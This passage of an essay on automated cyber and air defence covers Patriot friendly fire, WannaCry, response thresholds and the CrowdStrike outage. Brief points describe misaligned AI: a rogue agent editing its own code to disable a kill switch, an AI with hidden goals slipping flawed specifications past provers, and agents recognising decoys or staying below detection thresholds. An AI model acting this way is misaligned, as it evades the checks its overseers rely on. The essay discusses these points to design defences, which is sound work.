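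Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile, and holding fire could have been disastrous. Patriot watches lower airspace, which friendly aircraft also use. Hawley's early studies found that its rules could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases there. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed course after Patriot fired automatically at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, an experience that Hawley believes left it complacent.

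Even a low error rate can make friendly aircraft a large share of a battery's targets when they greatly outnumber missiles. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles pass a battery's radar, and the system mistakes one flight in 5,000 for a missile. It will fire at two friendly aircraft and nine missiles, so 18% of its targets will be friendly even though it classified 99.98% of the flights correctly. Two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts in 2003 were mistakes, the same share.

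After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to restore a human decision to the process. They left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot. Hawley disagreed because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

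The Patriot operators' training had prepared them poorly to supervise the system. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing acknowledging that operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied. *Not by Widgets Alone* (Armed Forces Journal) reports that the head of air defence artillery worried about a lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation". People who supervise a machine that rarely makes mistakes get little practice in noticing them.

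The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy. According to SpaceNews, it blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's data with that of other sensors as well. The panel was not surprised by the identification problem and could not understand why nobody had fixed it (Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). A better predictor that drew on several radars might have prevented both losses without giving Patriot any new power to act.

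Leaving the decision to people does not guarantee a better one. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes had several minutes to assess an approaching Iranian airliner, but they mistook it for a hostile fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both this disaster and the Patriot losses partly to the way the military buys and develops its software. Better displays and more testing with crews might have helped in both cases.

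### Stopping drones

Drones are harder to classify than ballistic missiles because they are often small and slow, and many harmless drones look the same. Defenders use guns, missiles, jammers that cut a drone's radio or satellite signals, and interceptor drones that ram the target. Ukraine's air force reported stopping roughly 80% or more of long-range drones in most months of 2025. A defence that stopped 80% of a wave of 500 drones would let 100 through. The air force's figures are a combatant's own and combine all the methods, so they don't show how well automatic systems work. People still piloted most interceptor drones in 2025, although some interceptors could steer themselves during the final approach.

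Jamming is quick and easy to automate, but it is less effective against a drone that no longer needs its pilot. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, a New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and AI had then chosen the specific target, probably propane tanks. Jamming the operators' link at that point would probably not have saved the station, and defenders would have needed a way to physically stop the drone.

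Getting permission to use counter-drone equipment can take far longer than the interception, and faster software doesn't help a unit that is still waiting for approval when the drones arrive. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the US military to speed up approvals for counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. His memo aims to cut the time for approving tested systems to connect to military networks to days or weeks, and it gives lawyers ten days to review a weapon. It also directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using a system. It does not change the rules on when they may fire.

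### An attacker inside the control system

Relays, Phalanx and Patriot all respond at machine speed without general intelligence. Their designers knew in advance what the danger would look like, such as a falling frequency or an object on a ballistic path. Drones and aircraft are less predictable, and an AI attacker could try to avoid matching any pattern the designers anticipated.

An attacker could give the defence false information. The directive lists spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and supply-chain tampering among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023). An attacker that learned how Patriot recognises a missile could make harmless objects look like missiles, so that the battery wasted its interceptors or hit a friendly aircraft. In June 2026, Senator Gallego's office published questions to Hegseth, including whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' efforts to cause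 such incidents deliberately. Commanders could respond by changing the firing procedure, but the change they made after the Tornado loss contributed to the next loss. An agent could change procedures faster, but it would first need to identify the deception correctly.

An attacker could also take over the controls. In December 2015, hackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies to open circuit breakers, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. The relays could not prevent this because there was no electrical fault and opening a breaker is a normal command. Staff restored the power by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, malware cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The malware's tool for disabling protective relays did not work.

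An intruder could also leave the relays running and change their settings. In the earlier example, the frequency fell by 1.5 Hz per second and generators began disconnecting at 57 Hz, after two seconds. If an attacker had lowered the first load-shedding threshold from 59.5 Hz to 56 Hz, the relays would not have cut off any customers until 2.7 seconds into the fall, when generators were already disconnecting.

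No agent could work out what had happened and correct the settings in two seconds. Defenders therefore have to find the intruder after it gains access but before it changes a setting or opens a breaker. The hackers in Ukraine spent months inside the companies' networks before they acted, which gave defenders plenty of time to find them. An AI attacker might need only hours to learn how a substation works, and operators would then face the same short deadlines as other cyber defenders. Until then, operators could compare the relay settings with a protected copy every few minutes, which needs only a simple program.

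## Can defences built before the attack remove the need to react?

Defenders who remove their weaknesses in advance could avoid having to react quickly to many attacks. Hutchins argues in his September 2026 essay that established measures, none of which need AI, prevent even the fastest automated attacks. His examples of such attacks include the Morris worm, Slammer and Emotet. Emotet spread by taking over victims' email and replying to their contacts in their name, and had infected 1.6 million computers when the authorities shut it down in January 2021.

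### WannaCry and its kill switch

Hutchins's best-known example is WannaCry, a worm that began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It encrypted each victim's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. Every copy first tried to contact a certain web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until Hutchins registered it that day. According to *WannaCry* (2017), by his employer, Kryptos Logic, he registered it as part of his routine tracking of malware, without yet knowing that it was a kill switch.

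By then WannaCry had encrypted a few hundred thousand computers. Kryptos Logic estimated that it infected another two to three million in the next two weeks without harming them. Hutchins gives a total of 3 to 16 million, but the upper figure seems to include repeat infections of the same machines.

The kill switch stopped the ransomware, but altered versions of the worm kept spreading. Mackenzie reports in *WannaCry Aftershock* that the security company Sophos detected 5.1 million attempted infections in the last three months of 2018, only 40 of which came from the original file. Sophos analysed 2,725 of the altered versions. Somebody had disabled the kill switch in every one, but the ransomware was also damaged, so they encrypted nothing. One of these versions appeared within two days of the outbreak. If its maker had left the ransomware intact, registering the web address would not have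 stopped it, and a rogue agent able to edit its own code could make the same change. Patched computers resisted every version, because they all needed the same flaw.

Microsoft had released the patch two months before the outbreak. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that every infected organisation in England's National Health Service was running unpatched or unsupported Windows, although officials had sent critical alerts in March and April. Better firewall settings would have protected even the unpatched machines. The attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Of those trusts, 46 reported disruption without being infected, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems while waiting for advice. Inspectors had visited 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. WannaCry therefore supports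 Hutchins on which defences work, but also shows that organisations may not put them in place.

flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* endorses Hutchins's measures but disputes his evidence. Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times while rejecting its figure for the growth of AI-enabled attacks, which comes from the same data. He also says that most criminals have not adopted generative AI, and outsiders cannot check this. The blog cites session logs, published in June, of an amateur who used consumer AI products to break into at least 14 companies. Hutchins could be wrong about how common such attacks are and still be right about how to stop them.

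One of Hutchins's measures, automatic quarantine, isolates a suspicious machine during an attack. This is a pre-authorised response, so even he does not rely on prevention alone.

### Limiting what one break-in can reach

In a flat network, every machine can connect to every other. Network segmentation divides the network into parts and allows only the connections that people need. Admin By Request, a security vendor, points out that a staff laptop rarely has a reason to connect directly to a backup server or to share files with the laptop at the next desk. A firewall that blocked file sharing between staff computers would have closed the route WannaCry used to spread inside many networks.

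Intruders also move by stealing logins from one machine and using them on the next. Companies often set the same administrator password on every computer, so one stolen password opens them all. Microsoft's LAPS tool gives each machine its own random administrator password. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps stored login secrets in a protected area that an intruder cannot read even after taking control of the machine.

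Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, models this kind of intrusion as a contagion that spreads along the links between accounts and machines. A simplified version shows why speed may not matter. Suppose each machine the intruder controls gives access to R new ones on average. If R is less than 1, the expected number of machines it ever controls is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

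If each compromised machine leads to R others on average, the intruder ends up with an average of two machines when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. Above 1, it may reach most of the network. These averages don't depend on speed, so a faster intruder gets the same number of machines sooner. They can mislead, however, because one administrator's laptop may hold logins for everything, and a capable agent would look for it. Defenders need to find and remove that access first.

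Segmentation also helps if it only slows the intruder. Under the earlier assumptions, an analyst who has to be woken at night can contain an intruder 57 minutes after the attack begins. Doubling the average breakout time from 29 minutes to 58 would give the analyst just enough time.

### Logins that a fake page cannot steal

In the phishing case, the employee typed a password into a fake login page. A one-time code sent to the employee's phone might not have helped. Darktrace's *A Snake in the Net* describes a criminal kit called Mamba 2FA, which sends the attackers whatever the victim types, including the code, so they can use it before it expires.

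A passkey prevents this because the employee has nothing to type. Their device holds a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the website. The key works only for the site that registered it, so the fake page cannot get a valid answer, and no alert or decision is necessary. A thief could still steal the open session from an infected computer after a genuine login, so companies also need to protect the computers.

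### Software without whole classes of flaw

Many serious security flaws are memory errors. A program written in C can write past the end of the space set aside for its data, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, as its developers wrote more new code in these languages.

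The protection depends on the software underneath. In November 2026 researchers disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in OpenJDK, the software that runs many Java programs. OpenJDK replaces one common operation with hand-written machine code to make it faster. A malformed input made that code write 64 bytes where there was room for at most two, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Java correctly reported an error, but only after the write, so even programmers who had followed every rule of the language were exposed.

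Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. The proof covers every possible input, so it gives assurance that testing can't. A function with two 64-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The code was only about 8,700 lines long, but the proof took roughly 20 person-years.

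A proof guarantees only what the specification states, and only if the rest of the system works. *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (The Hacker News, October 2026) described two flaws in the compiler of Wasmtime, a program meant to confine untrusted code. A faulty compiler can turn safe code into unsafe machine instructions. Verified software will also accept a correct password that was stolen.

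### Decoys

A decoy is a fake machine, file or login that no employee has a reason to use. Anyone who touches it is probably an intruder or a lost colleague, so the alarm produces few false positives. This matters because some companies receive 300,000 alerts a day, a problem that Hutchins described in a talk reported by SC Media. If one in ten of the machines an intruder can see is a decoy, and it picks machines at random, the chance that it has touched at least one after n attempts is

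1 − 0.9ⁿ.

That is 65% after ten attempts and 88% after twenty. Decoys can also reveal attacks on other people's systems. In November 2026, decoy servers run by the security company GreyNoise recorded a group exploiting a new flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, and running software that appeared to be written by AI.

Decoys help detect an intruder sooner, which gives people or automated systems more time to respond, but they don't stop the intruder themselves. An agent that learned to recognise decoys could avoid the alarm, although checking each machine would slow it down.

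### AI that finds and repairs flaws

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that secure open-source software without human help. Teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and repairing them, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up. The seven finalists received 54 million lines of code containing 70 planted flaws. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that together they found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43. The average patch took 45 minutes, and the cost was about $152 per successful task.

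The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. Memory errors are most common in C, so the results are weakest where repairs would help most, though six cases are too few to prove much.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as with an earlier model. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, and in October it widened access for vetted security teams. By then the project had verified at least 129,000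 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Repairs have lagged far behind in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, compared with 45 minutes in the contest, because people had to confirm it, report it and design a fix that broke nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that by November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

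That record probably understates the repairs, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Companies can also move faster when they own the code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws. But some findings were wrong. The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, rejected 19 of 34 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic puts its share of valid findings at 94.2%. One project isn't enough to show which figure is typical, but maintainers have to check every report either way.

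### Could a non-agentic predictor do the same work?

Most of these systems are agents. Anthropic's scanning tool, for example, maps a body of code, starts other agents to search it, sorts their findings and writes reports. But these agents work before an attack, and a person can reject what they produce. A bad patch usually wastes some of a reviewer's time, whereas an agent that disconnects the wrong server during an attack might shut down a hospital. Repairs can also wait for a human decision, so the argument that people are too slow is much weaker here.

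Some companies are already relaxing human review of patches. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Speed matters because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Google's researchers have found at least one criminal or state operation whose AI turns a new patch into a working attack without human help.

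A predictor could probably do much of the work of finding and fixing flaws. It could estimate how likely each part of a program is to contain a flaw, suggest an input that would trigger it and draft a patch. An ordinary program would then run the input on a test copy, apply the patch and run the tests again, and a person would approve the result. The contest finalists combined language models with conventional tools for analysing code, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A predictor is even better suited to writing proofs, because a simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. An AI with hidden goals couldn't get a false proof accepted, though it could suggest a specification that leaves out something important.

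This arrangement resembles the loop that turns a predictor into an agent, but it is much safer if the steps are fixed and the program cannot reach anything beyond the test copy. The search is less efficient than an agent's, because an agent can follow up whatever looks suspicious. In Computertrends' *John Hultquist, Google*, Hultquist, a Google threat analyst, says the company's Big Sleep project found flaws with models that are now outdated, by building good software around them and using more computing power. Big Sleep is itself an agent, so its results show only that the surrounding software matters a great deal. A direct test would be to run the same model on the same code twice, once with fixed steps and once with freedom to choose them.

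### Patches that arrive faster than people can install them

AI has increased the number of patches that organisations need to install. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday. The November batch contained nearly 1,100. A team that could test 100 a week would need 11 weeks to test them, and the next batch would arrive after four.

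By late October, the US government's list of exploited flaws included only 26 of the more than 4,000 that Microsoft had fixed that year, Hackaday reports. A team that knew which 26 to patch first would have a light workload, but it can't learn this from the list in advance, because a flaw is added only after somebody has exploited it. Predicting which flaws will be exploited could help, but attackers with capable AI may start using flaws that used to take too much effort to exploit.

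In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don’t Leverage AI are “Doomed to Fail”*, Joe Slowik of the data company Dataminr warns that security teams relying only on people are "doomed to fail". Hutchins would dispute this, but Slowik mainly suggests using AI agents to work out which parts of a network are vulnerable to a new flaw and how to protect them, while people still make the decisions. Much of that work is hardening, which the agents would speed up.

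### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some machines never get patched. Daily Maverick's *The economics of hacking no longer favour security systems* (2026) imagines a heating and alarm controller in a hospital basement that has been on the open internet for 15 years with its original password. It has escaped attack only because skilled attackers were too few to bother with it, but AI agents could try every such device cheaply.

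The hospital could replace the controller, or put it on a network segment where only one other computer can reach it. Old equipment also gets in the way of newer defences. Credential Guard blocks several outdated login methods, and companies that turn it on often discover how many of their systems still depend on those methods, according to Redmond Magazine's *Why Modern Windows Credential Security Requires a New Defender Mindset* (2026).

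### Flaws that only the attacker knows

A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited an undisclosed flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages companies' virtual machines, for more than two months before a fix came out in November 2026, Help Net Security reports. Both defenders and attackers can use AI to search for such flaws. flyingpenguin notes that eight openly available models all reproduced one of Mythos Preview's showcase discoveries, and one of those models costs 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). Confirming a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but the result suggests that restricting a single model won't keep defenders ahead for long.

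An organisation can also suffer from a flaw in somebody else's software. In November 2026, an attacker broke into Optimizely, whose code many websites load to test different versions of a page, and added code that stole card numbers from visitors. The malicious code reached the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN. Patching their own servers would not have helped, but they could have limited what outside code could do on their pages or removed it from payment pages.

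### People who open the door

Hultquist says that about 30% of incidents begin with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. If that is right, most incidents begin in ways that perfect software would not prevent. Emotet needed no software flaw because people trusted messages that seemed to come from someone they knew.

Criminals also phone a company's help desk, pretend to be an employee and ask for a login reset, according to Expert Insights' *AI Has Changed The Speed And Scale Of Cyberattacks*. A passkey won't help if the help desk then registers a new one on the caller's device. A company can forbid staff to reset a login until they have called the employee back on a number already on file. This delays honest callers by a few minutes, and the company can take as long as it likes before agreeing to a reset. But a caller who gets through has a genuine account and may need no malware. CrowdStrike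 found none in 82% of the attacks it detected in 2025, according to TechFinitive's *CrowdStrike’s 2026 Global Threat Report*. To stop such an intruder, defenders have to notice the account behaving strangely and cut it off, possibly within minutes.

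## How far can responses authorised in advance go?

A program can cut off a suspicious account within seconds if people have already decided when it should. Such a pre-authorised response has six parts. The trigger is the event that makes the program check for an attack, and the confidence threshold is how likely an attack must be before the program acts. The action is what the program does. The scope limits which machines or accounts the action may affect, the expiry ends it after a set time, and the reversal procedure lets people undo it sooner. A playbook combines several such responses to one kind of incident.

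The rule in the phishing case had only a trigger, a 60% threshold and an action. A more careful rule might freeze the account for four hours, let an analyst release it sooner, and require a person's approval before freezing more than ten accounts in an hour.

### Choosing the threshold

Let p be the probability of an attack, C the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the loss that the action would prevent if the attack were real. A program that acts wastes C with probability 1 − p. A program that does nothing gives up L with probability p. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

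pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L).

By this formula, the 60% threshold makes sense only if a false alarm does one and a half times as much harm as a missed theft. Making an employee log in again does far less harm than that, so the team should probably have set the threshold much lower.

L includes only the damage that the action can still prevent. Suppose isolating a laptop costs $100 and, if done at the first alert, would prevent a $50,000 loss. The threshold is then 0.2%. If the intruder has already done four-fifths of the damage, L falls to $10,000 and the threshold rises to 1%, so a later response needs stronger evidence.

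Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. This produces about ten real alerts and 1,000 false ones each day, so each alert has about a 1% chance of being real. Whether a 1% chance justifies a response authorised in advance depends on the response, as these invented costs illustrate.

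| Action | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Loss prevented (L) | Threshold | Act on a 1% alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | $100 | $50,000 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Freeze a manager's account for a day | $500 | $20,000 | 2.4% | No |
| Close the whole network | $5 million | $20 million | 20% | No |

When an alert has a 1% chance of being real, isolating a laptop prevents an average loss of $500 and wastes an average of $99. Closing the network would prevent an average loss of $200,000 and waste an average of $4.95 million.

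A second detector can raise the probability that an alert is real. Suppose it catches 90% of the attacks that the first one flagged and repeats only 1% of the false alarms. About nine real alerts and ten false ones would pass both checks, which raises the probability to 47%, enough to justify closing the network. But this works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If the same harmless maintenance script triggers both, the second alert adds almost no evidence of an attack.

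In practice, security teams want much stronger evidence than the formula requires. Microsoft's Defender software isolates machines and disables accounts automatically, and Microsoft says at least 99% of the detections behind these actions are correct. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that businesses should accept one or two mistakes in every hundred automatic actions. At the laptop threshold, a company would accept nearly 500 mistakes for each attack it stopped.

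The difference arises partly because each false alarm costs more when there are many. A company with 10,000 laptops that isolated 1,000 of them every day would have a tenth of its staff offline, and each mistake would cost more than $100. Employees would also press managers to switch the system off. But a 99% standard is very strict when attacks are rare. In the example, it would allow only one false alarm per ten million harmless events, and a detector set to meet it would probably miss more attacks.

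### Floods, ransomware and falling markets

A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic from many machines until it stops working. Cloudflare, whose network protects more than a fifth of the web, blocks these floods without human involvement. *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) explains that each server samples incoming data packets and looks for features that many of them share. The server compares several patterns of these features to find the one that best matches the attack without matching legitimate traffic. When enough packets match, it starts dropping them under a rule that expires after the attack ends. In May 2025 the system blocked a flood that delivered 37.4 terabytes in 45 seconds, the largest recorded at the time.

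People could not handle these floods one by one. Cloudflare (2026) reports record-breaking floods that lasted only 35 seconds. In its next report, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million floods aimed at networks between July and September, or about 8,200 an hour, and 96% of them ended in under ten minutes. If each one took an analyst 15 minutes, more than 2,000 analysts would have to be on duty at all times, and most attacks would still end before anyone decided what to do. Cloudflare sells this protection, and its reports count the attacks it blocked but not the legitimate traffic it blocked by mistake, though Yoachimik warns that aggressive filtering can disrupt internet calls and online games.

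Automatic containment deals with intruders who have already reached a machine. At the direct-selling company QNET, someone opened a malicious file and two detectors raised alerts within the same second. Microsoft reports that Defender took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose a response, and had cut the machine off from the network 128 seconds after the first alert. That is fast enough to stop the average criminal intruder from reaching a second machine, but not the fastest intruders. The machine could still contact Microsoft's security service, so staff could investigate it remotely. Microsoft chose the case to advertise the feature, and nobody knows what the intruder would have done next.

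Responses authorised in advance have the greatest advantage over people at night. In August 2023, according to Microsoft, Defender contained a stolen account at a medical research laboratory, where the first sign of the attack appeared at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. In another attack, it contained further accounts that the intruders had compromised. A simple rule can therefore follow an attacker from one account to the next, as long as each new account sets off the same trigger.

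Stock exchanges also stop trading by rule. US markets pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% limit applies. The rule can apply regardless of whether bad news or faulty software caused the fall, because a pause gives people time to find out. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, heavy automated selling helped push share prices down by several per cent within minutes. A futures exchange's software paused trading in one widely sold contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

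A trading halt gives people more time to decide, because prices can't fall further until trading resumes. Isolating a laptop similarly stops an intruder from spreading while an analyst investigates. The best pre-authorised responses may therefore be those that stop the damage temporarily and leave the harder decisions to people. They have to last long enough for people to make those decisions. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Defender reconnects an isolated machine automatically after a set period. If that period ended at six in the morning and the first analyst arrived at nine, an intruder could have three hours to spread before anyone investigated.

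### How a predictor can supply the probability

A fixed rule needs only the probability p from an AI, and a predictor without goals can supply it. Defender already works roughly this way. Several machine-learning models assess the evidence, and the software then takes an action from a fixed list. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose can pass doubtful cases to people. Someone defending a network could do the same with two thresholds, for example by closing the network automatically when p is above 20%, waking a manager when p is between 2% and 20%, and otherwise leaving the network open.

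A predictor could also decide where to harden the network during an attack. Microsoft says its version, "predictive shielding", estimates which machines or accounts an intruder will use next and restricts them in advance. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a large educational institution in which intruders abused Group Policy, the Windows feature that administrators use to send settings to every computer. Intruders who control it can distribute ransomware without breaking into each machine. Microsoft says its software stopped the intruders before they deployed any ransomware.

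People have to word the predictor's question carefully. Suppose they ask how likely an intruder is to steal data from a certain laptop, and the predictor knows that a program will isolate the laptop if the answer is high. If the answer is high, the program prevents the theft and the prediction turns out wrong. If the answer is low, the laptop stays connected and the theft goes ahead, so that prediction is wrong too.

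Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no influence, either because someone deletes it at once or because a response chosen beforehand goes ahead anyway. Defenders could ask both versions. If the chance of a $50,000 theft is 2% with no response and 0.5% after isolating the laptop, isolation prevents an average loss of 1.5% × $50,000 = $750, well above its cost of $100. The predictor only estimates what would happen in each case, and a few lines of human-readable code make the comparison.

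The rule also needs accurate probabilities. About one in a hundred of the alerts that a predictor scores at 1% should turn out to be real. A company that receives 1,000 such alerts a day can check this within days, and Microsoft checks new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely. But a company might face an attack that justifies closing its whole network only once in several years, so it would have the least evidence for the actions that do the most damage when they go wrong.

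### When attackers learn the rules

Attackers can buy the same security products as their victims and practise until an attack gets through. If they know the threshold for a response, they can stay below it. Honest people also change their behaviour when they expect a threshold to be reached. In January 2016 China introduced trading halts that paused the stock market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on two days in the same week, and many observers concluded that investors had rushed to sell before the halt. Regulators suspended the system within days.

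Random thresholds make a rule harder to evade. Suppose a program isolates any machine that copies more than 100 files a minute, and a thief who knows this copies 99. If the program instead picks a new threshold every hour, anywhere between 20 and 180, the average is still 100, but the thief has a 49% chance of triggering the rule in any given hour and a 97% chance within five hours. To be safe, the thief would have to copy no more than 20 files a minute, which gives defenders five times as long to notice. Random thresholds also cause more false alarms, because an employee who copies 60 files a minute would sometimes trigger the rule too.

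Rules that block packets by pattern don't work against a flood whose packets have little in common. In that case, according to Cloudflare's *FAQ*, the company uses a second system that tracks connections and drops packets that don't belong to a legitimate one.

The Slowloris attack uses very little traffic. It opens many connections to a server and never finishes its requests, so the server keeps waiting. Cloudflare defends against this by collecting each request itself and passing it to the server only when it is complete. This is a form of hardening, and it has no threshold for the attacker to stay below.

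### When attackers trigger the rules on purpose

An intruder could also use the defence itself to cause damage. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, tested this on a small network with 18 accounts. He imitated an intruder working by hand through several accounts until Defender detected an attack with high confidence. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the one used to administer the network, so nobody could log in to manage it.

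The threshold formula helps explain what went wrong. Wrongly disabling one account might cost a few hundred dollars. Disabling all 18 costs far more than 18 times as much, because nobody is left who can undo it. The threshold should therefore rise with each account disabled, and at some point the program should stop and ask a person. With a limit of three accounts an hour, 15 of the 18 accounts in the test would have kept working. But a real intruder with ten stolen accounts would keep seven until somebody answered.

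A company could also exempt its administrators. Defender allows this, but Microsoft advises against it because exemptions weaken the protection, and an intruder would have good reason to target an exempt account. One compromise is to exempt a single emergency account and keep its login details offline in a safe.

Enriquez's test involved very few accounts, and he imitated an attack across several of them, so it doesn't show that someone with one stolen account could shut down a large company. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should leave the feature on, since even a few extra minutes can help an intruder considerably. It recommends adjusting the settings for particular users and devices instead of turning the feature off.

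Enriquez also describes a real incident from 2025 in which the automatic response worked but confused the people it protected. An employee had typed a password into a fake site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The company's analysts did not realise their own software had done this, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in senior managers. Automatic responses therefore need to be easy to recognise, and Defender now marks the incidents in which it has acted.

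Blocking by address creates a similar risk. In some floods, attackers send ordinary servers requests that appear to come from the victim, and the servers reply to the victim. A rule that blocked every address sending the traffic would cut the victim off from those servers. Dropping only packets that match the attack pattern, and only while the attack lasts, does less harm.

### When nobody foresaw the attack

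A rule can respond to an attack's effects without describing how the attack works, as grid relays do when they react to a falling frequency whatever the cause. For example, a program could disconnect any computer that suddenly overwrites thousands of files, however the ransomware got in. OpenAI's new rule of pausing any activity behind an unexplained alert is broader still, and would apply to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined. Rules like these work only if the damage leaves a visible sign while there is still time to limit it. An intruder who quietly reads one important document might leave no such sign.

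The SANS Institute reports on an attack in which an AI agent issued about 20,000 commands and went from its first exploration to a full attack on many fronts in four days. The defenders mainly followed the standard playbook, but faster and on a larger scale than most teams have ever practised, and added a short list of new capabilities. This is a single case, and the figures come from the affected company, but it suggests that an attack by an agent need not differ in kind from earlier ones.

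When an attack is new, people can study it and write a rule that machines apply everywhere. Suppose criminals use a new method against 50 companies a day, and researchers need one day to write a rule against it. The first 50 companies are unprotected, but after that, every company that uses the rule can block the method within seconds, at any hour. People do not have to think at the attacker's speed for this to work, but it works only if attackers keep using the method for longer than it takes to write the rule.

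A capable AI attacker might hit all its targets within the first hour, before anyone had studied its method. It could also devise a different method for each victim, though that would take more time and money. A rule learned from one attack would then not protect the next victim, and pre-authorised responses would work only against steps the attacks had in common, such as copying large amounts of data. Agents that choose among several actions might handle the rest.

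### The cost of reaching every machine at once

Revising rules quickly is risky, because a mistake can reach every machine as fast as a good rule does. CrowdStrike's Falcon software detects attacks on customers' computers, and the company frequently updates it to recognise new techniques. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these updates as a routine operation, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, under 1% of the world's Windows computers, but it seriously disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

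CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information when the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of its list. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer. Earlier tests missed the problem because they accepted any value in the last position, so Falcon never tried to read it. The program that checked updates before release also missed it because it was designed for 21 values.

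The outage matters here because new rules travel through the same kind of channel as the faulty update, although it involved no false alarm or automatic response to an attack. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept restarting before they could receive the correction. Staff had to repair them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be running again. As in Enriquez's test, reversal failed because the fault had disabled the means of undoing it.

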